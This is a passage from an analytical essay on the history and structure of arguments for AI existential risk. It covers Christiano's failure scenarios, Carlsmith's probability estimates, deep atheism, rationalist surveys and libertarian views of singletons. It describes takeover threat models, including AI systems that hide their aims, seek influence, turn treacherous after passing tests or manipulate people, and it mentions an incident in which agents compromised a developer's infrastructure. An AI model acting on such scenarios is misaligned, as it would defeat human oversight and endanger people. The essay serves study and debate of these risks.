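People could also notice a problem without fixing it. A misaligned system could be useful enough that they keep using it while they argue about what to do. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure supports Garfinkel's prediction that failures would become visible before they were catastrophic. It is much weaker evidence that developers can remove the cause, or that they would stop for long if they couldn't.

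Garfinkel compared himself to a mathematician who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a proof. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may repair the proof, but until then nobody should treat it as established. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI fell roughly tenfold. He still supported more work on AI safety, but he was uncomfortable that millions of dollars and many careers depended on one book that people were moving away from and a few blog posts that nobody had developed properly.

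### Christiano's two failures and Ngo's second species

Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019), one of those posts, describes two ways people could lose control without a sudden jump. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety. An AI told to lower that count might prevent burglaries or make them harder to report. At first people see the problem and choose a better measure. As AI systems run more of society and get better at producing good numbers, people find it harder to tell what is really happening and gradually lose the ability to change course, even if no AI plans a takeover.

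In Christiano's second failure, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They do useful work while people can still replace them, because useful systems get more responsibility. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes many automated systems fail at once, and people can't regain control. This scenario keeps Bostrom's idea that AI systems could conceal their aims, but it doesn't require a single dominant machine or a sudden jump in capability.

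Lempel and colleagues also discuss a reply from Robin Hanson, who saw this as an exaggerated version of a familiar problem in economics. A car owner who hires a mechanic can't easily check the work, so the mechanic may charge for unnecessary repairs. Hanson said that economists had studied such cases for decades and hadn't found that the problem gets worse when the agent, here the mechanic, is cleverer. Christiano answered him, but the exchange soon ended. Hanson's comparison works best while courts, competitors and other customers can still discipline the mechanic. It is less reassuring about agents that might overpower the courts or that run the courts' computers.

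Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave a fuller restatement in "AGI safety from first principles" (2020). Its central idea, which he called the second species argument, is that people will build autonomous AI agents that are much more intelligent than themselves and have large-scale goals, that these goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo tried to avoid assuming that an AI would maximise a utility function. He treated agency as a matter of degree and divided it into traits such as planning, coherence and the scale of an agent's goals. A system could have a lot of one trait and little of another. A navigation program, for example, plans well but has no goals beyond the journey.

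### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered Ngo's analysis the closest to his own, but he was more doubtful about the comparison between species that gives Ngo's argument its name. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, which counts against the common claim that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how they make AI.

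His report, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put less weight than earlier work on self-improvement, sudden jumps and a single dominant actor. He asked how likely it was that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
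|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
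| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that successfully deceiving developers was a fairly specific behaviour that they would be looking for. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that people might respond to it with bans or strict new rules. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided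 human cloning. His version therefore allows for trial and error, but people might still fail to use it because AI improves too fast, careful developers fall behind careless ones, or some systems keep behaving well long after release.

Carlsmith called the figure unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high estimates for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

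Later events can raise the overall estimate without making alignment look any harder. Developers have put a great deal of effort into AI agents since 2021, which makes the first two premises easier to accept. If both are certain and the other four estimates stay the same, the result is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%, roughly double the original 5%. Carlsmith didn't explain his revision this way, but the calculation shows how much doubt about whether people would build such systems by 2070 had lowered his original estimate.

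Other researchers have adopted the structure of his argument. For instance, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence around claims closely related to these premises.

### When multiplying stages misleads

Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, a mistake he called the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages, because surviving the early ones was itself a sign of a strong candidate.

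Carlsmith discussed this problem and two related ones. People may fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people must have ignored or mishandled many warnings, which makes the fifth premise more likely than it seems today. The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone who never gives a premise more than a 90% chance will give an argument with ten premises at most about a 35% chance, and one with twenty at most about 12%, whatever the subject. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. An AI system might seek power even though nobody had a strong incentive to build it, so multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

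As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things must happen.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne asked instead how humanity might survive. They described four ways: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research that would make it that powerful, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. An optimist who puts the chance of destruction below 1% would have to give each way, on average, about a 68% chance of working if the previous ones had failed.

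This pushes people who dismiss the risk to say which protection they are relying on. But the method still multiplies a probability for each stage. If each of four protections has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6%, and adding a fifth with the same chance would halve it. Both methods help find where people disagree, but neither produces a total more reliable than the estimates that go into it.

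### Suspicious or refined?

People have kept worrying about AI while their reasons have changed. This may be a sign that the worry doesn't come from the reasons, as with a salesman who recommends the same car each time one of his reasons for buying it turns out to be false. It could also be that the idea is sound and only part of the argument for it needed replacing. Biologists, for example, kept natural selection when genetics corrected Darwin's theory of heredity.

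Carlsmith accepted that some of the arguments had changed, but he thought the central one had stayed much the same: advanced AI agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reasons to take power from people. He never considered a sudden jump in AI capabilities essential to this argument.

The history partly supports him. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to correct a badly stated purpose, and his warning involved no jump and no single dominant machine. Competition was an early concern too, since Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to stop people fighting over whose values the first superintelligence would have. So the later arguments weren't all invented to rescue Bostrom's. Success with ordinary AI also gave people a good reason to drop the jump from the argument. Once companies were building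 more capable systems directly, nobody needed a self-rewriting program to explain how a dangerous system could arise.

The conclusion changed as well. Bostrom had described catastrophe as a plausible default outcome, whereas Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%, and Garfinkel's estimate had fallen tenfold. The recommendation that more people should work on the problem stayed the same. It needs much less support than the claim that catastrophe is the default, because even a 1% chance of losing the whole future might justify it. Critics can fairly object that, with such a low threshold, refuting almost any premise of the argument will leave the recommendation unchanged.

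The suspicion applies most strongly to people who stopped expecting a sudden jump but remained nearly certain of disaster. The jump was the main reason to expect that people would get no practice on weaker systems. Without it, near-certainty requires another reason why people would fail to learn from smaller failures, such as competition between companies or a technical problem that stays unsolved no matter how many warnings they get.

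## Secular thought and distrust of nature

Someone who no longer expects a sudden jump in AI may still feel that disaster is the default outcome. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Carlsmith traces this feeling, especially in Yudkowsky's writing, to an outlook he calls deep atheism, a basic distrust of both nature and bare intelligence as sources of good. He compares it to the film-maker Werner Herzog's attitude in *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears as their friend until one killed and ate him. Herzog thought Treadwell had failed to take nature's "overwhelming indifference" seriously.

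### From the absence of God to the danger of AI

Carlsmith starts from ordinary atheism, which he calls shallow. It is the belief that no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being made the world. People who believe in such a creator can trust that whatever exists is good underneath, even if they can't see how. Without the creator, the fact that something exists doesn't show that it is good, so anyone who thinks a particular thing is good needs some other reason to think so.

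The next step in the argument is that, before any evidence is considered, an outcome nobody has steered is most likely to be worth nothing. The grains in a shaken box of sand can settle in a vast number of ways, and very few of them are sandcastles. If good outcomes are like sandcastles, an unsteered outcome probably isn't good. It probably isn't terrible either, because terrible things also have to be arranged in particular ways. How welcome the sand is depends on what a person values, though. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering should be quite happy with it, so Carlsmith remarks that an ethics focused on suffering is the optimistic one, at least before considering what the world is like.

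Many atheists expect nothing from nature but a great deal from reason. Yudkowsky's defence of the orthogonality thesis shows that he doesn't share their trust in reason. To a deep atheist, the hope that AIs will reason their way to morality looks like a remnant of religion. In Carlsmith's account of Yudkowsky's view, minds are part of nature, so a superintelligence would have more power than the rest of nature but no more concern for anyone.

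In this view, goodness comes from people. Evolution was not directed at their welfare, but it happened to give them love, friendship and pleasure, and they judge the world by these. An AI could be as powerful as people, or much more so, without having inherited any of this.

Deep atheism is also different from being willing to face facts. The self-described rationalists around *LessWrong* admire scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are, not as one would like them to be. A scout has to admit that the world might be horrible, but also that it might be fine. After looking carefully, a scout could conclude that parents, doctors and governments are mostly competent, and relax. Yudkowsky wrote instead, "You are not safe. Ever." Carlsmith objects that this claim about the world needs evidence like any other, and that Yudkowsky often treats people who disagree with such claims as though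 they had reasoned badly.

Even a real danger doesn't always justify vigilance. If there is a 1% chance that a doctor's advice is wrong, and the mistake would make the patient ill for 20 days, the expected loss is about five hours. A patient who spends a weekend checking the advice loses more time than that, and gains nothing unless their answer is better than the doctor's.

### Where Yudkowsky's distrust came from

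Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and when he rejected their religion he stopped trusting their judgment too. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he wrote that this "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me", and that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until they lose that trust. The hero of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* also has loving parents whose decisions he feels he can't rely on.

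Evolution was Yudkowsky's main example of a designer that doesn't care about what it makes. He wrote about wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and about old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. He also ridiculed biologists who had expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so that their prey wouldn't run out. As evidence he cited an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations. According to Yudkowsky, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that these beetles ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control group. He found nothing about female larvae in particular, though he allows that Yudkowsky may have meant another paper. The case for evolution's indifference doesn't depend on this experiment, but Yudkowsky, who often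 warned against wishful thinking, seems to have accepted a grim story too easily.

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* applies the same idea to intelligent beings. Humans meet an alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens consider this the essence of goodness, and they keep doing it even after they gain the ability to change themselves.

Carlsmith adds that many early rationalists came of age when the biologist Richard Dawkins was arguing publicly against religion, and learned some of their most important lessons by disagreeing with believers, often their own parents. Dawkins's *The God Delusion* came out in 2006, the year *Overcoming Bias* opened. In a 2011 *LessWrong* survey, *Common Sense Atheism* was the blog that respondents most often said had led them to the site. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, had grown up as an evangelical Christian and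 became head of the Singularity Institute that year. People with this background were used to noticing when someone believed something because it was comforting, and the idea that a clever enough machine would be kind seemed to them like another comforting belief.

Yudkowsky was also unusually hostile to death. At 17 he wrote that he had "had it" with a world in which 150,000 people die every day, and that people could end these deaths. His brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19. Yudkowsky wrote that his family had to assume a benevolent God had murdered Yehuda. He did "not believe the universe to be evil", but he was furious with a world that allowed such things. Carlsmith thinks the general acceptance of death was especially important in breaking many rationalists' trust in society. They saw ageing and death as an enormous disaster, and most people seemed to be making excuses for it.

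Yudkowsky turned against his own AI design two years before his brother died, so the death can't have caused that change. Atheism and anger about death can't explain it on their own either, because he already had both in the 1990s, when he was in a hurry to build a superintelligence. His hatred of death remained a reason to hurry until he lost his trust in intelligence.

### Does the argument apply to a trained AI?

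Developers don't make an AI by arranging matter at random. Carlsmith himself says that arguments about what to expect in advance can quickly become irrelevant. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but that gives car owners no reason to doubt that they own one. Similarly, perhaps one person in 500 is named Joe. If all of them give their name truthfully, and only one in 100,000 other people would falsely claim it, a stranger who introduces himself as Joe is over 99% likely to be telling the truth.

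A single sentence is strong evidence here because so few other people would say it. Good behaviour by an AI can be much weaker evidence, as in the treacherous turn. Suppose people think a system has only a one in 1,000 chance of having good goals, and any system with good goals would pass a set of tests. If one in 10,000 systems with other goals would also pass, then passing raises the chance of good goals to about 91%. If half of them would pass, it raises the chance only to 0.2%. The low starting figure matters most when tests can't separate good systems from bad ones.

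The origin of human values gives little idea which values a different process would produce. Evolution was indifferent and still produced parents who love their children, so an indifferent process can produce something good when caring about others helps whatever the process favours. But people judge evolution's results by values that evolution gave them, and the aliens in Yudkowsky's story could be just as pleased with their own values.

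An AI could also fail to be good without causing a catastrophe. A boulder is indifferent to people, but they can walk around it. An indifferent AI becomes dangerous only if it is also powerful and has some use for the things people need, and these are separate steps in the combined argument. Deep atheism is a good reason to demand evidence before trusting a powerful AI, but it can't establish that the evidence will be missing.

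### What LessWrong readers believed

Surveys of *LessWrong* readers give some idea of how common these views were. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the early ones by posting a questionnaire on the site. His *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 people who chose to answer, only 519 of whom could be shown to have posted there. The results therefore describe interested readers, who may differ from the small group that developed the case for AI risk.

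In 2011, 73.5% of respondents called themselves atheist and not spiritual, 9.9% called themselves atheist and spiritual, and 3.5% were theists. The share of non-spiritual atheists was higher in Alexander's much smaller earlier survey, reported in *Survey Results* (2009), and lower in *2022 Survey Results*, by the *LessWrong* user Screwtape. The latest survey with results listed in LessWrong's index, *Surveys*, is from December 2024 and also had far fewer respondents than the 2011 survey.

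| Survey | Respondents | Atheist, not spiritual | Atheist, spiritual | Agnostic | Theist, deist or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 73.5% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 2022 | 186 | 70.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| 2024 | 279 | 64.4% | 13.5% | 10.9% | 11.3% |

Atheists were a large majority every time. The decline may be real, but it may also reflect changes in who chose to answer from year to year.

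Fear of AI was much less common than atheism. When asked in 2011 which existential risk they feared most, 17.8% of respondents chose an engineered pandemic, 16.5% unfriendly AI (14 fewer people), 13.9% nuclear war, and 8.2% a natural pandemic. In 2012, AI's share fell to 13.5%, while the share for engineered pandemics rose to 23%. The 2012 question asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, so respondents could choose a pandemic and still think AI more likely to kill everyone. Alexander also asked about the most feared risk in 2009 but didn't publish a tally.

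These figures count against any simple link between atheism and fear of AI. In 2011, 909 respondents were atheists and 180 feared AI most. Even if all 180 were atheists, at least four out of five atheists did not choose AI.

One reader analysed the answers of 822 respondents in a comment on the 2011 results. The reader measured attachment to the site by combining how long people had been there, how many of Yudkowsky's essays they had read, and how many points other users had given them. Those with stronger ties were more likely to name unfriendly AI and less likely to be agnostic. But they were no more or less likely to have grown up in a religious family, so a personal break with religion like Yudkowsky's doesn't seem to have set the most committed members apart. They may have come to fear AI by reading the arguments, or people who already found the arguments convincing may have stayed longer.

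### The comparison with religion

Some scholars see the same ideas as a continuation of religion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argued in 2008 that books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those stories, God destroys a corrupt world, creates a perfect one and gives the righteous new bodies. In the technological version, machines transform the world and people escape death by moving their minds into computers.

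Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, but *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who expect AI to kill everyone. Thelot divides end-times stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people have frail bodies and limited minds, and forecasters announce the coming of superintelligence. Machines then take people's jobs and threaten to destroy humanity, until researchers solve the alignment problem and everyone enjoys abundance.

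The rescue and the utopia fit the Singularity Institute's early plan quite well, since its founders hoped to build a friendly superintelligence themselves, but they fit the predicted catastrophe badly. Thelot says that in both kinds of story the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", whereas for Bostrom or Yudkowsky a catastrophe would make paradise permanently impossible. It also wouldn't separate the saved from the damned, because a paperclip maximiser would kill everyone, including the people who had warned about it.

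The closest match to religion is an idea that a *LessWrong* member called Roko posted in July 2010. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped create it, because fear of this punishment would make people build it sooner. It could punish the dead by simulating them. The post badly frightened some readers. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, which helped make it famous as Roko's basilisk. In 2017 the anthropologist Beth Singler analysed it as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists. Forum members had already noticed the resemblance, and some said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school.

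Yudkowsky had already warned about cultishness in "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007). He argued that any group with a shared purpose, even a good one, will drift towards treating doubters as enemies unless it works to prevent this. In 2009 he answered the comparison with Pascal's wager. He wrote that the problem with the wager is its tiny probability, and that a large prize or loss doesn't make an argument Pascalian if the probability is substantial. This is a good answer for people who think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but not for those who think the chance is minute and rely on the size of the loss. In the 2022 survey, 10.1% of respondents said *LessWrong* was a cult, 27.2% said maybe and 62.7% said no. Some of these answers were probably jokes, because the previous question was whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered them the secrets of the universe.

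Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as a sign of old and repressed anxieties. Their resemblance to older fears can't establish this. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted ends of the world, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who names a date. But the list could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

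Deep atheism explains the content of the fear better than a comparison with religious apocalypses does. Those usually have an evil power that wants to do harm, whereas Yudkowsky feared a machine that would do harm without hating anyone. Deep atheism also explains why he reversed his view of AI. His hope of defeating death with technology can't explain the reversal, because he held that hope both before and after it.

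The religious comparison better explains why the same few people pictured both an end to death and an end to humanity, and why some of them reorganised their lives around the question. It also points to a bias that deep atheists can miss. People may enjoy believing they live at the decisive moment in history, even if they expect it to go badly. Someone who guards only against comforting beliefs may accept a frightening one without checking it, as Yudkowsky seems to have done with the beetles.

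The rationalists' winter solstice, a secular ceremony, shows both influences. Of the 181 people who answered a question about it in 2022, 38 had attended. Carlsmith first went just after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Like a religious service, the gathering brought people together at a dark time of year, but nobody promised that things would turn out well. He remembers the speakers' message as "it might not be OK; we don't know", and he was grateful that nobody had tried to comfort him without evidence.

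## Libertarian thought and distrust of institutions

A high proportion of the Extropians were both atheists and supporters of free markets, and Max More, who led their institute, thought one insight might explain both views. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that religious believers can't see how life could arise without a designer, and socialists can't see how an economy could work without a planner. In his view, both overlook spontaneous order, a pattern that arises when many parts follow rules and nobody plans the whole. His examples included languages, living things and markets.

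The economist Friedrich Hayek had popularized the same argument for markets. A shopkeeper learns much about customers from experience and couldn't explain it to an official. Prices still reflect this knowledge, so other people can respond to it without anyone collecting it. Max More concluded that central planners would fail "no matter how powerful their data processing capacities". He was writing about officials, but the claim would apply equally to a superintelligence that tried to run the world.

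Max More admired evolution because it builds complicated things without a designer, but Yudkowsky came to fear it because nothing in the process ensures that the results are good. The same fear is a reason to distrust markets, since nobody steers them either.

### What the Extropians wanted

*The Extropian Principles*, which More (1996) posted to the mailing list, included "Spontaneous Order" as one of its five principles. He hoped society was moving beyond democracy towards a system in which power is spread among many independent people who coordinate through the market. He wrote that Extropians rejected central control by experts and would "vigorously resist" anyone who used the state to impose judgments about the safety of people's voluntary experiments on themselves. The reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues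 that private firms could replace the state. In his critical essay *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the vast majority of Extropians radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

Some wanted to privatise the law. In *Privately Produced Law*, first published in the group's magazine, Bell (1991) proposed that competing organisations should sell legal protection. His model was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten to twelve people vouched for each other's conduct and paid the fines of members who broke the law. People no group would vouch for could hardly do business away from home. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, pointed out in 1997 that such a market might not produce libertarian laws, because protecting a freedom that most people hate could cost more than its supporters can afford.

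Another of More's principles was "Dynamic Optimism", and he accused some environmentalists of making irresponsible predictions of doom. Libertarian politics alone therefore can't explain the fear of AI.

### A "very small-'l' libertarian"

In a 2011 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine published by a libertarian think tank, Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a minarchist, someone who wants the state to do as little as possible. He said his libertarianism rested mainly on a factual belief that about 90% of the time, when someone has a bright idea for government action, somebody will botch it or it will have unexpected side effects, and that most of the time it will do more harm than good. He said he wouldn't be a libertarian if he lived in a world of honest politicians and careful officials, where such ideas usually worked.

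Yudkowsky's 90% figure was an impression from the news and history books, not a count. But because his belief was about what usually happens, it left room for exceptions, which a belief in absolute rights would not. The essay doesn't discuss AI; its closest topic is technology that could rewire human brains. He thought this might be possible, but the idea of putting the system that banned marijuana and allowed tobacco in charge of it made him want to "run screaming into the night".

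Other *LessWrong* readers were less libertarian than he was. In the *2011 Survey Results*, 34.5% of respondents called themselves liberal, 32.3% libertarian, 26.6% socialist, 2.8% conservative and 0.5% communist. One reader found that respondents with stronger ties to the site were more often libertarian, almost entirely because they had been there longer. The reader guessed that early members had come from *Overcoming Bias*, which was fairly libertarian, and that more people from outside the United States had joined since.

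Fear of AI was significantly linked to how many of Yudkowsky's essays people had read and how many points other users had given them, even leaving aside time in the community. Libertarianism wasn't significantly linked to either. This suggests that the fear spread more with the arguments than with the politics, though it doesn't directly compare libertarians with everyone else.

A libertarian could still become pessimistic about AI if they doubted that governments would act together in time, noticed that competition can destroy what everyone values, or concluded that people keep their rights only while they have something to bargain with.

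### Governments that act too late

Someone who expects governments to mishandle housing policy will probably expect them to mishandle an AI treaty too. In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky called strategies that need everyone's cooperation unworkable, and thought those that need a majority could sometimes work if people had decades. He preferred strategies that a single capable team could carry out. This helps explain why the Singularity Institute tried to build a safe AI instead of campaigning for a ban. But his argument was about cooperation in general, so its link to his libertarianism is an inference.

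Nate Soares, who led MIRI for several years, wrote in 2023 that he had spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect government intervention to work.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this distrust. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. But the treaty against their spread did not open for signature until 23 years after the first bomb. Governments can cooperate, so this form of pessimism depends on AI improving too quickly for them to do so in time.

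### Competition that nobody wants

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every farmer has this same reason to switch off the filter, even though they would all earn nothing if everyone did.

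Alexander named this kind of competition after Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children. He feared such competition would eventually destroy art, love and even consciousness, because a competitor willing to give these up for more power will beat one that keeps them. AI makes this worse, since machines might be able to give up far more than people can and still compete.

"Meditations on Moloch" clearly connects competition with AI, but Alexander was arguing against libertarian confidence. He had first used its fish farm example in a list of objections to libertarianism. Carlsmith writes that fear of Moloch adds another layer to deep atheism, because it extends the distrust of nature to free markets and spontaneous order. More had seen a small part of this problem in August 1996, when he decided to drop Spontaneous Order from his principles, partly because it might imply that Extropians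 liked every spontaneous order and whatever it produced.

Libertarians have an answer to the fish farm problem. In More's view, property rights should make polluters pay for the harm they do. If somebody owned the lake and charged each farm $999 a month for the damage its waste did to the others, every farmer would run the $300 filter. This works if the owner can measure the damage and collect the money, but no owner can charge AI companies this way, because nobody owns the world they compete in.

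### When people have nothing to sell

By August 1996, the Extropians were already discussing humans' bargaining power with AIs. Max More suggested on their mailing list that AIs might arrive before good robots. He thought people would be in a strong position while AIs needed them for physical work, but that AIs in computer networks could still extort a great deal. He therefore wanted researchers to think about the values they built into AIs.

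Hanson replied that More overestimated how much values matter and underestimated institutions. The United States isn't usually at war with Mexico, he wrote, and this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Armies deter attacks, laws deter crime, and people need each other. He saw little to fear from AIs that weren't enslaved, owned property and had allies like everyone else, but he thought people should fear AIs that could do their jobs better for less money.

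Hanson had also said that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. Bostrom answered in September that a superintelligence could manipulate people with advice that seemed reasonable, much as Vinge had argued in 1993. Bostrom thought a malicious one could probably annihilate humanity within decades. In 1999 he added that it wouldn't need to be malicious, since it might have a use for people's atoms.

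Hanson's reasons for peace can support a pessimistic conclusion. If people can do nothing that AIs need and can't defend themselves, two of those reasons no longer apply. Hanson didn't draw this conclusion, though More came close to it, so it is an inference from their texts. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument explicitly in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argued that states serve citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, and may stop serving them when AI replaces both.

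Bell quotes David Friedman's argument that a market in law would protect individual rights, because people will pay much more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. That is plausible when everyone has roughly similar wealth. But if a gardener can pay $1,000 a year to protect a plot of land and an AI company would gain $1 million a year by taking it, the company can outbid the gardener.

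Hanson returned to the question in 2009 and compared people in a world of advanced robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to offer, so they want neighbours who respect property. He thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he recommended that humans and robots live among each other, so that many alliances would include both.

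A shared law makes robbery riskier, but powerful groups can respect property among themselves and still exclude outsiders from its protection. European settlers in North America enforced each other's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

### One power over everyone

In 1999 Yudkowsky described a government as a small group of people with no special moral right to force their choices on others. By March 2000 he was defending the idea of a superintelligence with final control over everyone, which he called the Sysop, short for system operator. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) gives a first-hand account of Yudkowsky presenting this idea to an audience of five in about 2001.

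Yudkowsky argued that if a thousand people wanted to become superintelligent and fought it out, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, but that was 300 times better. The comparison assumes that rivals can't make peace, and he thought mutual deterrence would fail between superintelligences. The proposal kept some of minarchism, because the Sysop's main job would be to stop people from harming each other. Yudkowsky explained in 2001 that the Sysop was his prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would choose, and that the superintelligence could choose otherwise.

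Anders Sandberg answered that August with More's argument about planners. He argued that a ruling AI would have to process about as much information as the rest of society combined, and would have to grow more complicated as society did. This is a stronger objection to an AI that runs the economy than to one that only prevents murder, since a court doesn't need to know prices to forbid murder. But Sandberg also thought that no finite calculation could identify every dangerous technology in advance, so the Sysop would have to accept some unknown risks or forbid everything it couldn't prove safe.

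Meanwhile, Bostrom was developing the broader idea of a singleton, which he defined on the list in September 1998 as a power that faces no external competition. That November he added that a singleton might contain many independent minds, and that its goal could even be to let people live as they like without coercion. A libertarian could therefore want a singleton that guaranteed liberty, provided there was some way to keep it to that purpose.

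In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave several reasons for wanting a singleton. It could prevent arms races, stop one country or group from using a technological lead against everyone else, and keep competition from pushing evolution towards a terrible future. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, a danger Hanson had described. But he warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single country ruins its economy, people can leave and other countries can overtake it. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power forever.

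Bostrom later asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* what would happen if an invention made mass killing easy. If anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions, preventing a catastrophe might require far more policing and international control than exist today. Alexander reached a similar conclusion about competition. He admitted that central control risks producing another Stalin, but he wanted "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

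Hanson has worried for years about world government. In *Will World Government Rot?* he asks whether global governance will decay as past empires did, since it has no outside competitors to replace it. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he warns of a world government that works well but has the wrong goals. It might keep its residents happy and block any rival while humanity shrinks towards extinction.

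Carlsmith objects that people who fear AI can end up wanting for themselves the power they fear an AI would take. Yudkowsky thought that the first people with a powerful enough AI should use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he didn't advocate that. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do. If people object to a ruler only for having the wrong values, they will make an exception for one who shares their own. Checks and balances exist partly because people have often misjudged such rulers.

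Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues instead that no singleton could last, because its parts would fight each other once they had no common enemy. Even if that's true, a singleton that lasted a century could do or prevent permanent damage. Power could also become dangerously concentrated without anyone planning a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project might become one, and tentatively favors a government-led project because a private company might align its AI with its chief executive.

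### Charging for the risk of extinction

Soares argued in 2023 that a strict libertarian could object to AI development without making an exception to their principles. If a factory fills a neighbour's air with lead dust, its owner should pay for the damage. Someone who takes a large risk with other people's lives, keeps the profits if it succeeds and can't pay if it fails is in effect stealing from them. Ordinary liability insurance doesn't help if everyone dies, because nobody would be left to claim. Soares therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone in advance for putting them at risk.

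Suppose people would each accept $10,000 to take a 1% risk of death. A developer who imposed that risk on eight billion people would owe them $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of annual world output, so the project would stop. If the risk were one in a million, the same rate would be $1 per person, or $8 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. Requiring developers to compensate people for risk would therefore amount to a ban only if the danger were substantial, and libertarians who agree about property rights can disagree completely about how large the danger is.

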